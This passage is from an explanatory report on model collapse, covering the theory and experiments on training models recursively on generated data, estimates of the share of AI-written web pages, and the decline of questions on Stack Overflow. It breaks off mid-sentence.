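Contamination could do lasting damage even if people kept writing as much as ever. When each generation of models trains on text that the previous generation wrote, small errors can add up. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues made this problem widely known with *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), which describes two stages of model collapse. Early on, models lose the rare cases in the original data. Later, their output bears little resemblance to that data and usually has far less variety.

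### How errors build up

Most of the damage comes from sampling error. Suppose that one of 1,000 posts on a repair forum is about a mouse nest in a dryer vent. Even a perfect model, whose probability of writing about each topic equals that topic's share of the posts, has a 37% chance ($0.999^{1000}$) of never mentioning the mouse nest in 1,000 new posts. A topic that fills 50 of the original 1,000 posts is practically certain to appear again.

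If no post mentions the mouse nest, the next model is not trained on it and cannot bring it back. If two posts mention it, it is more likely to survive the next generation, but it can still disappear later. Overall, the chance that it disappears within ten generations is 84%. In theory, only one topic eventually remains, and each topic's chance of being that one equals its original share of the posts. With 1,000 posts, that could take hundreds or thousands of generations, so the early loss of rare topics matters more in practice.

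Shumailov and colleagues describe two further kinds of error. One comes from the limits of what the model can represent. If the data have two peaks and the model can only represent a single bell curve, it will put a lot of probability between the peaks, where there is little data. On its own, this error happens only once, because the next generation's data do follow a single bell curve. The other comes from the training procedure, which may not find the best version of the model even with unlimited data. Each generation is trained on the previous one's errors as if they were accurate data, and adds its own.

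A model can degrade even when its form matches the data. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024) proves that when a two-peaked model is trained on two-peaked data, the spread around each peak still shrinks to zero if every generation trains only on the previous generation's output.

### The experiment behind the claim

Shumailov and colleagues tested Meta's OPT-125m, a language model with 125 million parameters. They first trained it further on a collection of Wikipedia articles. Then they cut the articles into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model write the next 64 tokens after each block, which gave them an artificial dataset as large as the original. They trained the next model on this dataset and repeated the process for several generations. They ran each experiment five times.

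They measured perplexity on real Wikipedia text. Perplexity is $e^L$, where $L$ is the loss used in pre-training, and a perplexity of 34 means that the model's uncertainty about the next token equals that of a choice among 34 equally likely tokens. OPT-125m scored 115 before the extra training and 34 after training on the real articles. Training on generated text alone made the score 20 to 28 points worse. The resulting scores of 54 to 62 are still much better than 115, so these models had learned a good deal from generated text.

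Given a passage about medieval church towers, a ninth-generation model produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Over the generations, the models produced more and more text to which the first model assigned a high probability, along with some that it would never have produced.

In another version, each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original articles and degraded only slightly. But these models trained for ten passes over the data instead of five, so the original articles may not explain the whole difference.

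Shumailov and colleagues generated text with beam search, which probably made the degradation worse. Beam search looks for a highly probable continuation instead of drawing one at random, so it avoids unusual wording from the start. It also tends to repeat phrases, but when the researchers penalised repetition, perplexity doubled, so repetition alone did not cause the collapse.

Image models can degrade quickly too. In *A Markovian View of Iterative-Feedback Loops in Image Generative Models*, Vats, Crandall and Goree (2026) repeatedly retrained image generators from scratch, each time on pictures made by the previous generator. Handwritten digits stayed recognisable but became repetitive. Photographs of varied objects lost most of their content within five rounds and turned into textures or blobs of colour.

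### Replacing the old data or adding to it

In most of these experiments, each generation's output replaced the data that came before it. On the web, by contrast, archives keep old pages when new ones appear. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) therefore compared replacement with accumulation, where every generation trains on the original data plus everything earlier models have written.

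"Is Model Collapse Inevitable?" reports experiments on small language models, with 9 to 125 million parameters, trained on simple children's stories. When stories generated by the models replaced the earlier ones, the models got worse with each generation. When the generated stories were added to the earlier ones, the models stayed as good or improved slightly. Accumulating data also kept the error roughly constant over eight generations of a model that predicts the shapes of molecules. It worked less well for pictures of faces, where the error still rose slowly and details such as glasses disappeared. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the "real" stories in the language experiment, so it tested the effect of keeping the original data, not of keeping human writing.

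Gerstgrasser and colleagues also proved a result for linear regression, in which a model predicts a number from a weighted sum of $d$ inputs. Each generation adds $T$ examples with random noise of variance $\sigma^2$. After $n$ generations, the expected error is

$$E_{\text{replace}} = \frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}\, n, \qquad E_{\text{accumulate}} = \frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{i^2}.$$

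If each generation's data replace the earlier data, every generation adds the same amount of error. If the data accumulate instead, those from generation $i$ make up only $1/i$ of the total when they first enter training, and their effect on the squared error is $1/i^2$. The sum of these terms never exceeds $\pi^2/6$, or about 1.64.

The amount of data explains only part of the difference. Gerstgrasser and colleagues considered a compromise in which developers discard the old data each round but generate a new dataset as large as the accumulated one would have been. The error then grows slowly but without limit, roughly like $1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \dots + \tfrac{1}{n}$ after $n$ rounds.

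| Generations | Replace | Replace with a growing dataset | Accumulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |

*Error relative to the first generation; the third column is approximate.*

The threshold is in how fast the generated dataset grows. If the dataset grows in proportion to the number of generations, the error eventually exceeds any limit. Slightly faster growth can keep the error bounded. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) proves this for a dataset that grows like $t^{1+s}$ by generation $t$, with any $s$ above zero.

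Even with accumulation, the error can end up 64% higher than in the first generation. Whether this counts as model collapse depends on the definition, and *Context Collapse* (2026) reports that researchers have used eight. Some apply the term to any increase in error caused by synthetic data, while others require a rapid and critical decline. Gerstgrasser and colleagues use it for error that grows without limit, so by their definition accumulation prevents collapse. Experiments in *Collapse or Thrive* on bell curves, other probability distributions and language models support the view that developers can contain the problem.

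### A bell curve with 100 samples

A simpler example shows what happens when developers throw out the old data but keep collecting some new human data. Suppose a model has to learn the distribution of people's heights, which follows a bell curve. It estimates the mean and variance from 100 people and then generates 100 new heights to train the next model.

The usual estimate of the variance is the average squared distance from the sample's own mean. Because that mean is fitted to the same 100 heights, the estimate is on average only 99% of the true variance. The expected variance therefore shrinks by 1% per generation and halves in about 69 generations ($0.99^{69} \approx 0.5$).

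Dividing by 99 instead of 100 keeps the average variance across runs constant, but Shumailov and colleagues proved that the variance still goes to zero. The average stays constant only because the variance becomes extremely large in a few runs, while a typical run still loses about 1% of its variance per generation.

Now let a share $r$ of each generation's data be fresh measurements of real people. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) studies a similar setting. If $v_t$ is the expected variance and $v_0$ the true one, then

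$$v_{t+1} = 0.99\,\big[(1-r)\,v_t + r\,v_0\big],$$

and the variance settles where shrinkage and fresh data balance:

| Share of real data | Variance in the long run, compared with the original |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0% |
| 0.1% | 9% |
| 1% | 50% |
| 10% | 91% |
| 50% | 98% |

This ignores drift of the mean. If the model's average height drifts from the true average, the real and generated heights centre on different values, which adds some spread. Including this effect raises the figures for 1% and 10% real data to about 66% and 95%.

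The variance always falls as the share of real data shrinks, but never suddenly. Each share also has only one stable state, so this loop has no tipping point.

### A small share of flawed data

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, reached a much more pessimistic conclusion. They found that even 1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its dataset grows. They also used linear regression, but their synthetic data had a consistent flaw, as if a chatbot always gave the same wrong date for a battle. For a large dataset of $n$ examples, of which a share $p$ is synthetic, the error is approximately

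$$E \approx \sigma^2\frac{d}{n} + p^2c^2,$$

where $c^2$ measures how far the synthetic data differ from the real data. More data reduce the first term but not the second.

How much this matters depends on the size of the dataset. If $d = 100$, $\sigma^2 = c^2 = 1$ and 1% of the data is synthetic, the second term is 0.0001. With 10,000 examples, the first term is 0.01, so the synthetic data hardly matters. With a million examples, the two terms are equal, and with 100 million, the error is about 100 times what it would have been with real data alone.

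This is compatible with the result of Gerstgrasser and colleagues, who showed that error stays bounded over many generations. Dohmatob and colleagues asked whether error keeps falling towards zero as the dataset grows. A model can have a bounded error and still stop improving. Dohmatob and colleagues' result has no threshold either, because halving the share of synthetic data cuts the second term to a quarter.

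The most important assumption is that the flaw stays the same. If better models make fewer mistakes, $c^2$ falls. Dohmatob and colleagues also trained versions of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on mixtures of real and generated children's stories. The generated stories were good, and adding moderate amounts of them slowed the models' improvement. They expected improvement to level off eventually.

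Giving the synthetic data less weight was not enough in their analysis. With plenty of real data, the best weight for flawed synthetic data was close to zero, so a developer would do better to leave it out. That is easy for data the developer generated on purpose, but hard for AI-written pages that nobody has labelled.

### How much real data is enough

*Lost in Retraining* (Jangjoo, Marsili and Roudi, 2025) studied exponential families, a group of fairly simple statistical models that includes the bell curve. It found that adding one data point from outside the loop in each round of retraining may be enough to prevent collapse, however many data points the model generates itself, but that the effect depends on the model and the data. King's College London's announcement of the research, *Scientists come up with way to overcome AI 'Data Cannibalism'* (May 2026), made the stronger claim that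 a single outside data point could prevent collapse "in all cases".

The bell-curve example helps explain this result. With 100 heights per generation, one real height makes up 1% of the data, and the variance settles at about half the original. With 10,000 heights per generation, one real height makes up only 0.01% of the data, but each generation also loses only 0.01% of its variance, so the variance still settles at about half the original.

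A model can avoid collapse and still be inaccurate. In one example, Jangjoo and colleagues analysed a model of counts, such as the number of typing errors on a page. Suppose the true average is 2. If the model trains only on its own output, its estimate eventually falls to zero and stays there. With $m$ real pages in each round, their formula implies that the estimate keeps fluctuating around 2 with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2/(2m)}$. With 100 real pages, that is 0.1, but with only one it is 1, so estimates of 1 or 3 would be common.

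According to the university's announcement, building prior knowledge into the training can also prevent collapse. This worked in some of the models, but in the typing-error example, the prior that Jangjoo and colleagues tried did not keep the estimate from falling to zero. They warn that large neural networks, because they have so many parameters, work under very different conditions from those in the theory.

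In September 2026, Marchi, Silvestre and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Model Collapse*, concluded that more human data is needed than earlier work had implied. In their model, each round adds human and generated examples to a growing dataset, with $\mu$ human examples for every generated one. If $\theta$ is the list of probabilities that the model gives to the possible outputs and $\theta_0$ is the corresponding list for people, then, apart from small training errors,

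$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = \tau(\theta) - \theta + \mu(\theta_0 - \theta).$$

Here $\tau(\theta)$ stands for what the model writes, which depends on a setting called temperature, $T$. Temperatures below 1 make likely outputs more likely. For example, a model that gives one of two possible answers 60% of the time at $T = 1$ gives it 69% of the time at $T = 0.5$.

This equation can produce a threshold. If people give two answers to a question equally often and $T = 0.5$, the even split is stable only if $\mu$ is above 1, which means that more than half of the new data must come from people. Below that, a small lead for either answer reinforces itself. With one human example for every two generated ones, the model eventually gives one answer 79% of the time, and which answer it favors is random. The model then has two stable states but no hysteresis, because raising $\mu$ above 1 restores the even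 split. At $T = 1$ there is no threshold, and any steady supply of human data keeps the even split stable.

In experiments where Gerstgrasser and colleagues replaced the data in each generation, language models also deteriorated faster at a low temperature (0.3) than at a temperature of 1.

Marchi and colleagues wanted a guarantee that the model stays close to a balanced state, even with a huge number of possible outputs. An earlier analysis had measured closeness by ordinary geometric distance, which can be misleading when there are so many outputs. For example, two models that each spread their probability evenly over a different half of 10,000 outputs share no outputs, yet their distance is only 0.02 on a scale that goes up to 1.41. Marchi and colleagues used a measure that puts two such models as far apart as possible. With this measure, a guarantee requires more human data.

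They showed that their ratio is sufficient, but not that it is necessary. For two equally common answers at $T = 1$, their formula requires more than eight human examples per generated one, even though any positive ratio works in their equation at that temperature. For 100 equally common outputs, it requires more than 20,000. The result shows that the earlier guarantee was too weak to rule out serious distortion, but it does not establish how much human data a language model needs.

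### Selection by a verifier

Developers rarely train on everything a model writes. They can keep only the answers that pass an automatic check, as in training on verifiable rewards, or that another model rates highly. This filtering adds information from outside the loop, even if no human writes anything new.

Suppose a model answers 60% of problems correctly, and a verifier accepts 95% of the correct answers and 5% of the wrong ones. Then 97% of the accepted answers are correct, so the next model can learn from much better data than its predecessor typically produces.

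A bad verifier can have the opposite effect. Suppose it is biased towards answers that sound confident, and accepts 75% of wrong answers but only 50% of correct ones. If each new model matches the accuracy of the answers it trained on, accuracy falls from 60% to 50%, then to 40% and 31%. In this simple loop, the threshold is where the verifier accepts correct and wrong answers at the same rate. Accuracy rises towards 100% if it accepts correct answers at a higher rate than wrong ones, and falls towards zero if it accepts them at a lower rate.

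Even a perfect verifier doesn't protect variety. A proof checker rejects every wrong proof, but it can't restore an unusual method missing from the model's attempts. Marchi and colleagues add that filtering takes a lot of computing power and may only delay collapse if the verifier is unreliable. Many subjects also lack a reliable verifier. It is easier to test whether a function sorts a list than whether an account of someone's childhood is true.

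Another option is to detect AI-written text and leave it out. Drayson, Yilmaz and Lampos, in *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse*, propose using a detector to choose the training data. Unlike a verifier, a detector looks for signs of who wrote a text, so it could reject a correct AI-written explanation and keep a person's mistake.

### Models that train on each other

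In the cases discussed so far, each model learned from its own predecessors, but a web crawl contains text from many companies' models. Wu, Zhou and Su (2026), in *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?*, represent the models as a network, with an arrow wherever one model trains on another's output. They prove that whether collapse occurs depends on how the models are connected to stable sources, such as human data or an old model that no longer changes.

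In a hypothetical group of four companies, Company A trains each new model only on its own previous model's output, and its models collapse because nothing corrects their errors. Company B trains on both human text and A's output, and its models also collapse because A's growing errors keep entering their training data. Company C trains only on human text, and Company D trains only on C's output. Their models remain stable, even though D never trains on human text directly. If A added human text to its training data, all four companies' models would be stable.

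In this theory, a single connection to human data can therefore determine whether several models collapse. The proofs cover linear regression and some other standard statistical methods, and Wu and colleagues ran experiments on small image datasets. A real company in B's position could filter A's output or stop using it. The theory doesn't imply that models should avoid learning from each other, and Wu and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that models can improve when they all learn from one another, though they also become more alike.

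### Synthetic data in large-scale pre-training

Experiments closer to commercial practice have found both benefits and problems. Kang and colleagues found that mixing rephrased text with ordinary web text sped up training, and they saw no sign of collapse with rephrased text at any scale they considered realistic. Textbooks that a model had written from scratch were riskier. A mixture containing one third textbooks beat ordinary web text once the dataset exceeded about 20 billion tokens, but one containing two thirds did worse than web text alone.

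The difference makes sense if human writing supplies much of the information. A rephrased page keeps most of the information in the original, whereas the model that wrote the textbooks started from keywords and had to supply the rest itself. Using a larger model to write the synthetic text did not reliably help, and models with about 8 billion parameters worked just as well.

These experiments covered only one generation, so they cannot show whether errors would build up over ten. The largest datasets had 200 billion tokens, less than a hundredth of the 22 trillion used to train some of the K2 models. Kang and colleagues extrapolated their results to 8 trillion tokens. They also found that a high share of synthetic data harmed larger models more, which is a reason for caution about the biggest systems.

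*How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested the effect of adding synthetic examples to the training data of AI agents, which learn by carrying out tasks. The added examples at first raised the agents' success on new tasks, but adding more eventually reduced it. The study defined collapse as the point where success fell 5% below the level reached with real data alone. With AutoPlay, one method of making synthetic data, this happened at a little over three synthetic examples per real one. Methods whose examples moved away from the real data faster reached collapse sooner. The 5% threshold is a convention applied to a smooth curve, so it does not mark a tipping point.

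According to Live Science's *How can we prevent AI models from cannibalizing themselves*, model collapse has not happened in any AI system in active use. Models have kept improving despite the trillions of synthetic tokens in their training data, but developers choose and inspect much of this material. The improvement is therefore weaker evidence about the effect of AI-written pages that enter a web crawl unnoticed.

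### What "irreversible" means

Shumailov and colleagues wrote that training on generated text causes "irreversible defects" in models. Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, say that recovery after a collapse is "nearly impossible". This is true inside a closed loop, where models train only on their own output. Once the mouse nest has disappeared from the data, further training will bring it back only by accident.

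However, a developer who still has clean data can leave the loop by discarding the degraded model and training again on that data. This may waste a lot of money.

In the bell-curve example, a developer can reverse most of the damage by adding real data, without starting again. Suppose the variance has fallen to half the original after 69 generations without real data, and from then on 10% of each generation's data is real. The variance climbs back to 78% of the original after ten generations and 87% after twenty, and eventually levels off at 91%. Even if the variance had fallen to zero, it would recover to 62% in ten generations.

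Degradation is harder to reverse when clean data are unavailable. A company could lose its only copy of an old archive, or no longer be able to separate human text from AI-written text in recent crawls. For new subjects, such as a programming language whose users discuss their problems only with chatbots, clean data may never have existed.

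## How much of the web is written by AI

As AI writes more of the web, developers have a harder time finding training data free of AI output. Recent estimates of AI's share range from 10% to 50%, mainly because researchers counted different kinds of pages.

### Estimates from 10% to 50%

The lowest estimate comes from the Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026). The researchers took 10,000 random English-language pages from each of 49 Common Crawl archives, dating from January 2021 to July 2026, and ran them through Open Pangram, a free AI detector. In July 2026, 10% of the pages showed significant signs of AI authorship. Among pages with a publication date after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the share was 35%.

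Both figures can be right, because a crawl contains many old pages. For example, if pages published since ChatGPT's release made up 29% of the crawl, and AI wrote 35% of those pages and none of the earlier ones, the overall share would be 10%.

Commercial sites have much more AI-written text than public institutions. In 2026 the detector flagged 9.35% of .com pages, but only 1.03% of .edu pages, which mostly belong to American universities, and 0.76% of .gov pages. The .gov figure is imprecise because the sample had only 669 .gov pages, of which about five were flagged.

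In *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) looked only at newly published sites. They drew 33 monthly samples, covering August 2022 to May 2025, from the Internet Archive, a nonprofit that saves copies of web pages. By mid-2025, about 35% of new sites were AI-generated or AI-assisted.

Dolezal and colleagues also tested some common fears about AI text. AI pages were 33% more similar in meaning to one another than human pages were, although both groups scored close to zero (0.070 and 0.053) on a scale that goes up to 1. Months with more AI text also had more cheerful pages. They found no significant link between the amount of AI text and factual errors or uniformity of style. This is only weak reassurance, because with 33 months of data a correlation has to reach about 0.34 to count as significant, so they could easily have missed a modest effect.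 The links they did find are uncertain too, since anything else that changed steadily over those years would correlate with AI text.

The highest estimate is in *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, which the marketing agency Graphite published in May 2026. Graphite sampled 55,400 English articles from Common Crawl and averaged the results of three commercial detectors. A year after ChatGPT's release, 36% of new articles were mostly AI-written. The share reached 48% after two years and has stayed near 50% since early 2025.

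*DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026) classified whole sites instead of single pages. It found that 20.9% of the sites that Common Crawl archived between January and July 2026 consisted mostly of AI-written prose, up from 2.0% in late 2022. The largest study, *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026), analysed 5.1 million pages in all languages and corrected for the detectors' errors.

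| Study | What it counted | Period | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bestvater and colleagues | All English pages in a crawl | July 2026 | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | Pages dated after ChatGPT's release | July 2026 | 35% |
| He and Govindan | English sites that are mostly AI-written | January–July 2026 | 21% |
| Visokay and colleagues | Pages in any language with enough text | August 2026 | 24% |
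| Visokay and colleagues | The same, English only | August 2026 | 33% |
| Dolezal and colleagues | New English sites | Mid-2025 | 35% |
| Graphite | New English articles | Early 2026 | 50% |

### Why the figures differ

Graphite's estimate is high partly because it counted only pages that were laid out as articles or lists, had at least 100 words and carried a publication date. These criteria probably favour blogs and marketing sites, which have the most use for cheap text, over shop listings and forum threads. Graphite may also undercount human writing because some paywalled sites block Common Crawl, as Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025) points out.

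The dated pages in the Pew study are a selective group too. Only 10% to 15% of pages in a crawl carry a date, and Pew Research Center warns in its methodology that the dated pages are not a random subset of the web. The match with Dolezal and colleagues' 35% may therefore be partly luck.

The gap between the 10% of English pages that Bestvater and colleagues found in their Pew study and the 33% that Visokay and colleagues found is harder to explain, since both teams ran Open Pangram on Common Crawl data collected a month apart. Visokay and colleagues left out pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text, which were 42% of all pages in the archives. If the Pew sample had the same share of short pages and the detector flagged none of them, the 10% would become 17% of the longer pages. Visokay and colleagues also corrected for false alarms and for AI text the detector missed, which was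 more than a quarter of the AI text in their English tests. The same corrections would raise the Pew figure from 17% to roughly 22%. The rest of the gap may come from the detector's settings. Visokay and colleagues probably used a cut-off that flagged pages more readily, because the detector flagged 4.5% of English-only pages from before 2022 in their study, compared with about 1% in the Pew study.

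The studies also seem to disagree about the trend. Graphite found almost no growth after early 2025, but Visokay and colleagues found that the AI share of all pages had sped up, from 4.6 percentage points a year to 8.1. The difference between stock and flow could explain this. Suppose new pages replace a random fifth of a crawl each year, and AI's share of new pages rises and then levels off, roughly as in Graphite's data:

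| Year | AI share of new pages | AI share of all pages |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 4.0% |
| 2 | 42% | 11.6% |
| 3 | 50% | 19.3% |
| 4 | 50% | 25.4% |
| 5 | 50% | 30.3% |

In this example, AI's overall share grows by about 4 percentage points in the first year and almost 8 in the third, although its share of new pages has stopped growing by then. The overall share would keep rising towards 50% for many years.

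### Detector errors and edited text

Open Pangram flagged about 1% of .com pages from 2021 and early 2022, when almost nobody was publishing AI text. False positives at that rate hardly affect the 2026 result for .com pages, 9.35% of which were flagged. False positives matter a lot for .edu pages, because the detector flagged about 0.5% of them before ChatGPT, half of the 2026 figure.

The choice of detector can also affect whether AI appears to have overtaken people. Graphite's *More Articles Are Now Created by AI Than Humans*, from October 2025, reported that AI-written articles overtook human-written ones in November 2024. It relied on one detector that wrongly flagged 4.2% of human articles. When Graphite switched to three detectors that were more accurate, its estimates of AI's share fell by 3.3 percentage points on average. In the new estimates, AI led only in the last quarter of 2025,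 with 50.9%, and its share fell to 49.9% the next quarter.

Detectors miss some AI text as well. Epoch AI, a research institute, tested three commercial detectors on text by recent models. The detectors caught nearly everything written from a simple prompt, but when a model imitated a particular author, they missed 10% to 18% of passages, and about a quarter or more in scientific writing. Free detectors can do much worse. Binoculars, which He and Govindan used, identified none of the test sites they made with GPT-6 Sol or Claude Opus 5.5, so they treat their 20.9% estimate as a lower bound. A commercial detector did far better in a small test, but checking 100,000 sites with it would have cost over $100,000 instead of about $300.

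Visokay and colleagues' correction is only as accurate as their estimates of these errors. They combined Open Pangram with Binoculars for English text, but in their fitted model Binoculars did barely better than guessing on real web pages, so their result depends mostly on Open Pangram.

Most of these studies also count human writing edited by AI as AI text. The Pew study counted any page that scored at least 0.2 on a scale from 0 (fully human) to 1 (fully AI-generated). If a nurse describes her own ward and asks a chatbot to tidy up the prose, her page could be counted alongside those of a site that generates thousands of recipes, even though hers contains something new that a later model can learn. A method by He and Govindan, designed to avoid this problem, misclassified fewer than 1% of test sites on which a model had only rewritten human text.

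### From web pages to training data

Even a perfect count of AI-written pages would not give their share of training data, because filtering, quality weighting and deduplication can each raise or lower that share.

Suppose AI wrote a share $w$ of the pages in a crawl, and the filters keep a share $a$ of AI pages and a share $h$ of human pages. AI's share of what remains is

$$\frac{wa}{wa + (1-w)h}.$$

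With Visokay and colleagues' figure of 24% for $w$ and filters that keep 10% of human pages, the AI share falls to 14% if the filters keep 5% of AI pages and rises to 39% if they keep 20%.

Quality filters do not reliably remove AI text. He and Govindan found AI-written sites even though they counted only pages that had passed the filter for Dolma, an open training dataset. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) reports tests of text from Poison Fountain, a project that supplies deliberately flawed material to spoil AI training. The filters rejected text because of its format, not its errors. Those for the C4 dataset kept 50.8% of the text, those for FineWeb 13.0% and those for DCLM 0.1%.

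Some filters may favor AI prose. DCLM's quality classifier was trained with AI-generated answers to instructions as examples of good text and ordinary web pages as bad examples, according to *Train a Unified Multimodal Data Quality Classifier with Synthetic Data* (2025). *SmolLM2* (2025), which describes a small language model, reports that a good mix of web text was 40% DCLM and 60% FineWeb-Edu, a version of FineWeb selected by a classifier trained on another model's ratings. But a developer who gives more weight to well-known sites would get less AI text. Visokay and colleagues estimated that AI wrote 11.6% of pages on the most heavily linked sites and 27.5% on the least linked.

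Removing duplicates can also raise or lower the share of AI text in a dataset. The software may keep only one copy of a press release that appears on 500 sites, but keep all 500 chatbot versions of "ten things to do in Porto" because their wording differs. However, *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) describes removing duplicates only within each crawl. An old page that appears in 20 crawls can therefore stay in the dataset 20 times, which favours writing from before ChatGPT.

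Including older crawls in training data lowers the share of AI text further. *EngGPT2* (2026) describes a model whose training data included web text from 96 crawls between 2013 and April 2024. Visokay and colleagues put the AI share of .com pages at only 7% in early 2024. If a crawl from 2026 supplied a tenth of a model's training text and the rest came from before ChatGPT, the 14% to 39% in the example would fall to between 1.4% and 3.9%.

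### AI text in actual training sets

Training data contained machine-written text well before ChatGPT. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021), an audit of C4's 156 billion tokens, found significant amounts of such text, including the output of translation software, and predicted that its share would grow. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) makes a similar prediction about Common Crawl, but expects little AI text in DCLM's raw data, which dates from before 2023.

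Much less is known about how much AI-written web text the leading models of 2026 trained on. GPT-6 Astra trained on pages crawled as late as May 2026, so its data almost certainly includes some that AI wrote. The K2 Team's data includes roughly 10 trillion tokens of deliberately added synthetic text. That would exceed the amount included by accident even if AI had written all 6.75 trillion tokens of web text that the team rated.

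### Rising shares and thresholds

The AI share of new pages can rise without people writing less. If people publish 100 pages a month and AI starts adding another 100, the AI share goes from zero to 50% while human output stays the same. If both then drop to 50 pages a month, the share stays at 50% even though people are publishing half as much.

He and Govindan found that, among sites that turned up in Bing searches, the typical AI-dominated site had 2.3 times as many newly archived pages after ChatGPT's release as before, while the typical other site had 0.7 times as many. The drop on other sites could mean that people are publishing less, but older sites may slow down anyway, and the Internet Archive may have changed how often it visits them. AI has also replaced human writing on some sites. He and Govindan compared earlier and later pages on 34,172 sites, and on 14% of them the text became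 clearly more machine-like after ChatGPT's release. When they shuffled the dates at random, only about 1% of sites showed such a change.

The growth of AI text could also be explained more simply, without a self-reinforcing loop: it is cheap to produce and can make money. In He and Govindan's Common Crawl sample, 80% of AI-dominated sites had a clear financial incentive to attract visitors, compared with 60% of other sites. None of these studies tested whether AI text in one model's training data leads people to publish more AI text later, which evidence for a loop through training data would have to show.

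Graphite suspects that the plateau in its data comes from a self-correcting feedback loop, in which publishers cut back on AI articles because they do badly in search. Other evidence casts doubt on this. In He and Govindan's Bing searches, AI-dominated sites had a median rank of 12, only slightly worse than the median of 11 for other sites. *RAG Collapse* (2026) estimates that AI wrote 38.9% of the pages that ChatGPT cited in January 2026 and 42.7% of those it cited in June.

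The AI-written share of new articles is a different quantity from the AI-written share of a model's training data, and no one has shown that either has a threshold at 50% for a commercial model. Marchi and colleagues' example did have a threshold at one half, but it involved only two possible answers and a low temperature.

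## Why people publish less once they can ask an AI

AI's share of the web can grow even if people write as much as before, but on Stack Overflow people have almost stopped posting questions. *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports 109,120 new questions in the site's public database for November 2022, the month of ChatGPT's release, and 969 for September 2026. Wikipedia has lost readers, but the evidence that it has lost editors is much weaker.

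### From a lost visit to a lost expert

AI begins to displace publishing when people stop visiting the sites where they would have posted. Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026) summarises yearly surveys in which the share of developers using AI tools rose from 44% in 2023 to 79% in 2025. In the 2026 survey, 64% said they visited Stack Overflow less often for simple questions, according to a company statement quoted in Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026). Search engines can also keep people away. PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026) describes a randomised experiment with 1,065 Chrome users, in which Google's AI Overviews cut clicks to outside websites by 39.8% when they appeared.

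Someone who gets a working answer from a chatbot has no reason to post the question on a Q&A site, where others could have answered it. Sites with fewer visits therefore get fewer questions and fewer answers.

The effect on future experts takes longer to appear. Many people who answer questions on these sites started out by asking them. SmarterArticles' *When Nobody Asks the Basic Question* (2026) describes a study of seven Stack Exchange communities by Junlei Du and colleagues at Beijing Normal University. On the two sites about AI and data science, where many questions involve code, the share of newcomers still active after a year fell from 11.5% before ChatGPT's release to 6.0% afterwards. The drop was smaller on the sites about statistics, physics and chemistry (12.7% to 9.7%) and on those about cooking and travel (6.9% to 5.1%). This fits the idea that people are asking chatbots instead,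 since a chatbot can replace a forum more easily for code than for advice about a particular hostel.

On the two code-heavy sites, 57.7% of regulars (users with at least ten recorded interactions) stayed from one period to the next before ChatGPT and 54.1% did afterwards, which is not a statistically significant change. But a community can shrink even if its regulars leave no faster than before, because fewer newcomers may replace them. Suppose 42% of regulars leave every year, so a core of 100 needs 42 recruits a year to keep its size. If only about half as many newcomers stay, the core gains 22 recruits a year and shrinks to about 52 members, at which point it also loses 22 a year. The connected core of the Data Science site shrank more steeply than this, from 70 users in 2019 to four in 2024, although some of that fall may have come before ChatGPT.

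With fewer readers, the remaining experts have less reason to stay. They answer for free, and part of their reward is that other people read their answers, vote for them and remember who wrote them.

### Which losses cause further losses

So far this chain runs in one direction, from chatbots to fewer experts. It becomes self-reinforcing only if having fewer experts causes more of the earlier losses.

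Sun (2026), in *When AI Improves Answers but Slows Knowledge Creation*, describes how losing contributors and readers could lead to further losses. Posting a question takes time and can be embarrassing, so people do it only if they expect a useful reply. When contributors leave, useful replies become less likely and fewer people ask. Contributors also find it harder to answer when they have less earlier work to build on. Losing readers can also discourage the experts whose answers attracted them.

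Other effects counteract the decline. If the number of questions falls faster than the number of people willing to answer them, each remaining question gets more attention. The remaining questions may also be more interesting once the routine ones are gone, which would give experts a reason to stay. In Sun's model, AI tools draw on the public archive, so they become less useful as the archive gets worse, and some people return to the forum.

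Du and colleagues found that the median wait for a first answer rose by two to five hours in all three groups of sites. This suggests that losing contributors lengthened waits more than having fewer questions shortened them, though waits would also rise if the questions became harder. Nobody has shown that the longer waits drove many people away, so it is unclear whether the self-reinforcing links are strong enough to create a tipping point.

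AI can also help people contribute. University of Florida researchers Qiu and Shan found that users of online help forums who wrote answers with AI posted almost 17% more answers a day than those who didn't, though participation fell among people who relied on AI heavily. These answers also add AI-written text to the forum, so even when AI keeps people posting, it may contaminate future training data.

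### ChatGPT's effect in the first six months

Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024), in *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms*, estimated how much of Stack Overflow's early decline was due to ChatGPT. The weekly total of questions and answers fell from about 60,000 to 40,000 in the six months after ChatGPT's release. Some of that drop might have happened anyway, so they compared Stack Overflow with four similar sites where they expected ChatGPT to have less effect.

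Two of these were the Russian version of Stack Overflow and Segmentfault, a Chinese site for programmers. ChatGPT was not officially available in Russia or China, although some people there used it through VPNs. The other two, Mathematics and MathOverflow, cover university-level and research mathematics, which the free version of ChatGPT did badly at that time.

The method is called difference-in-differences. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues fitted the equation

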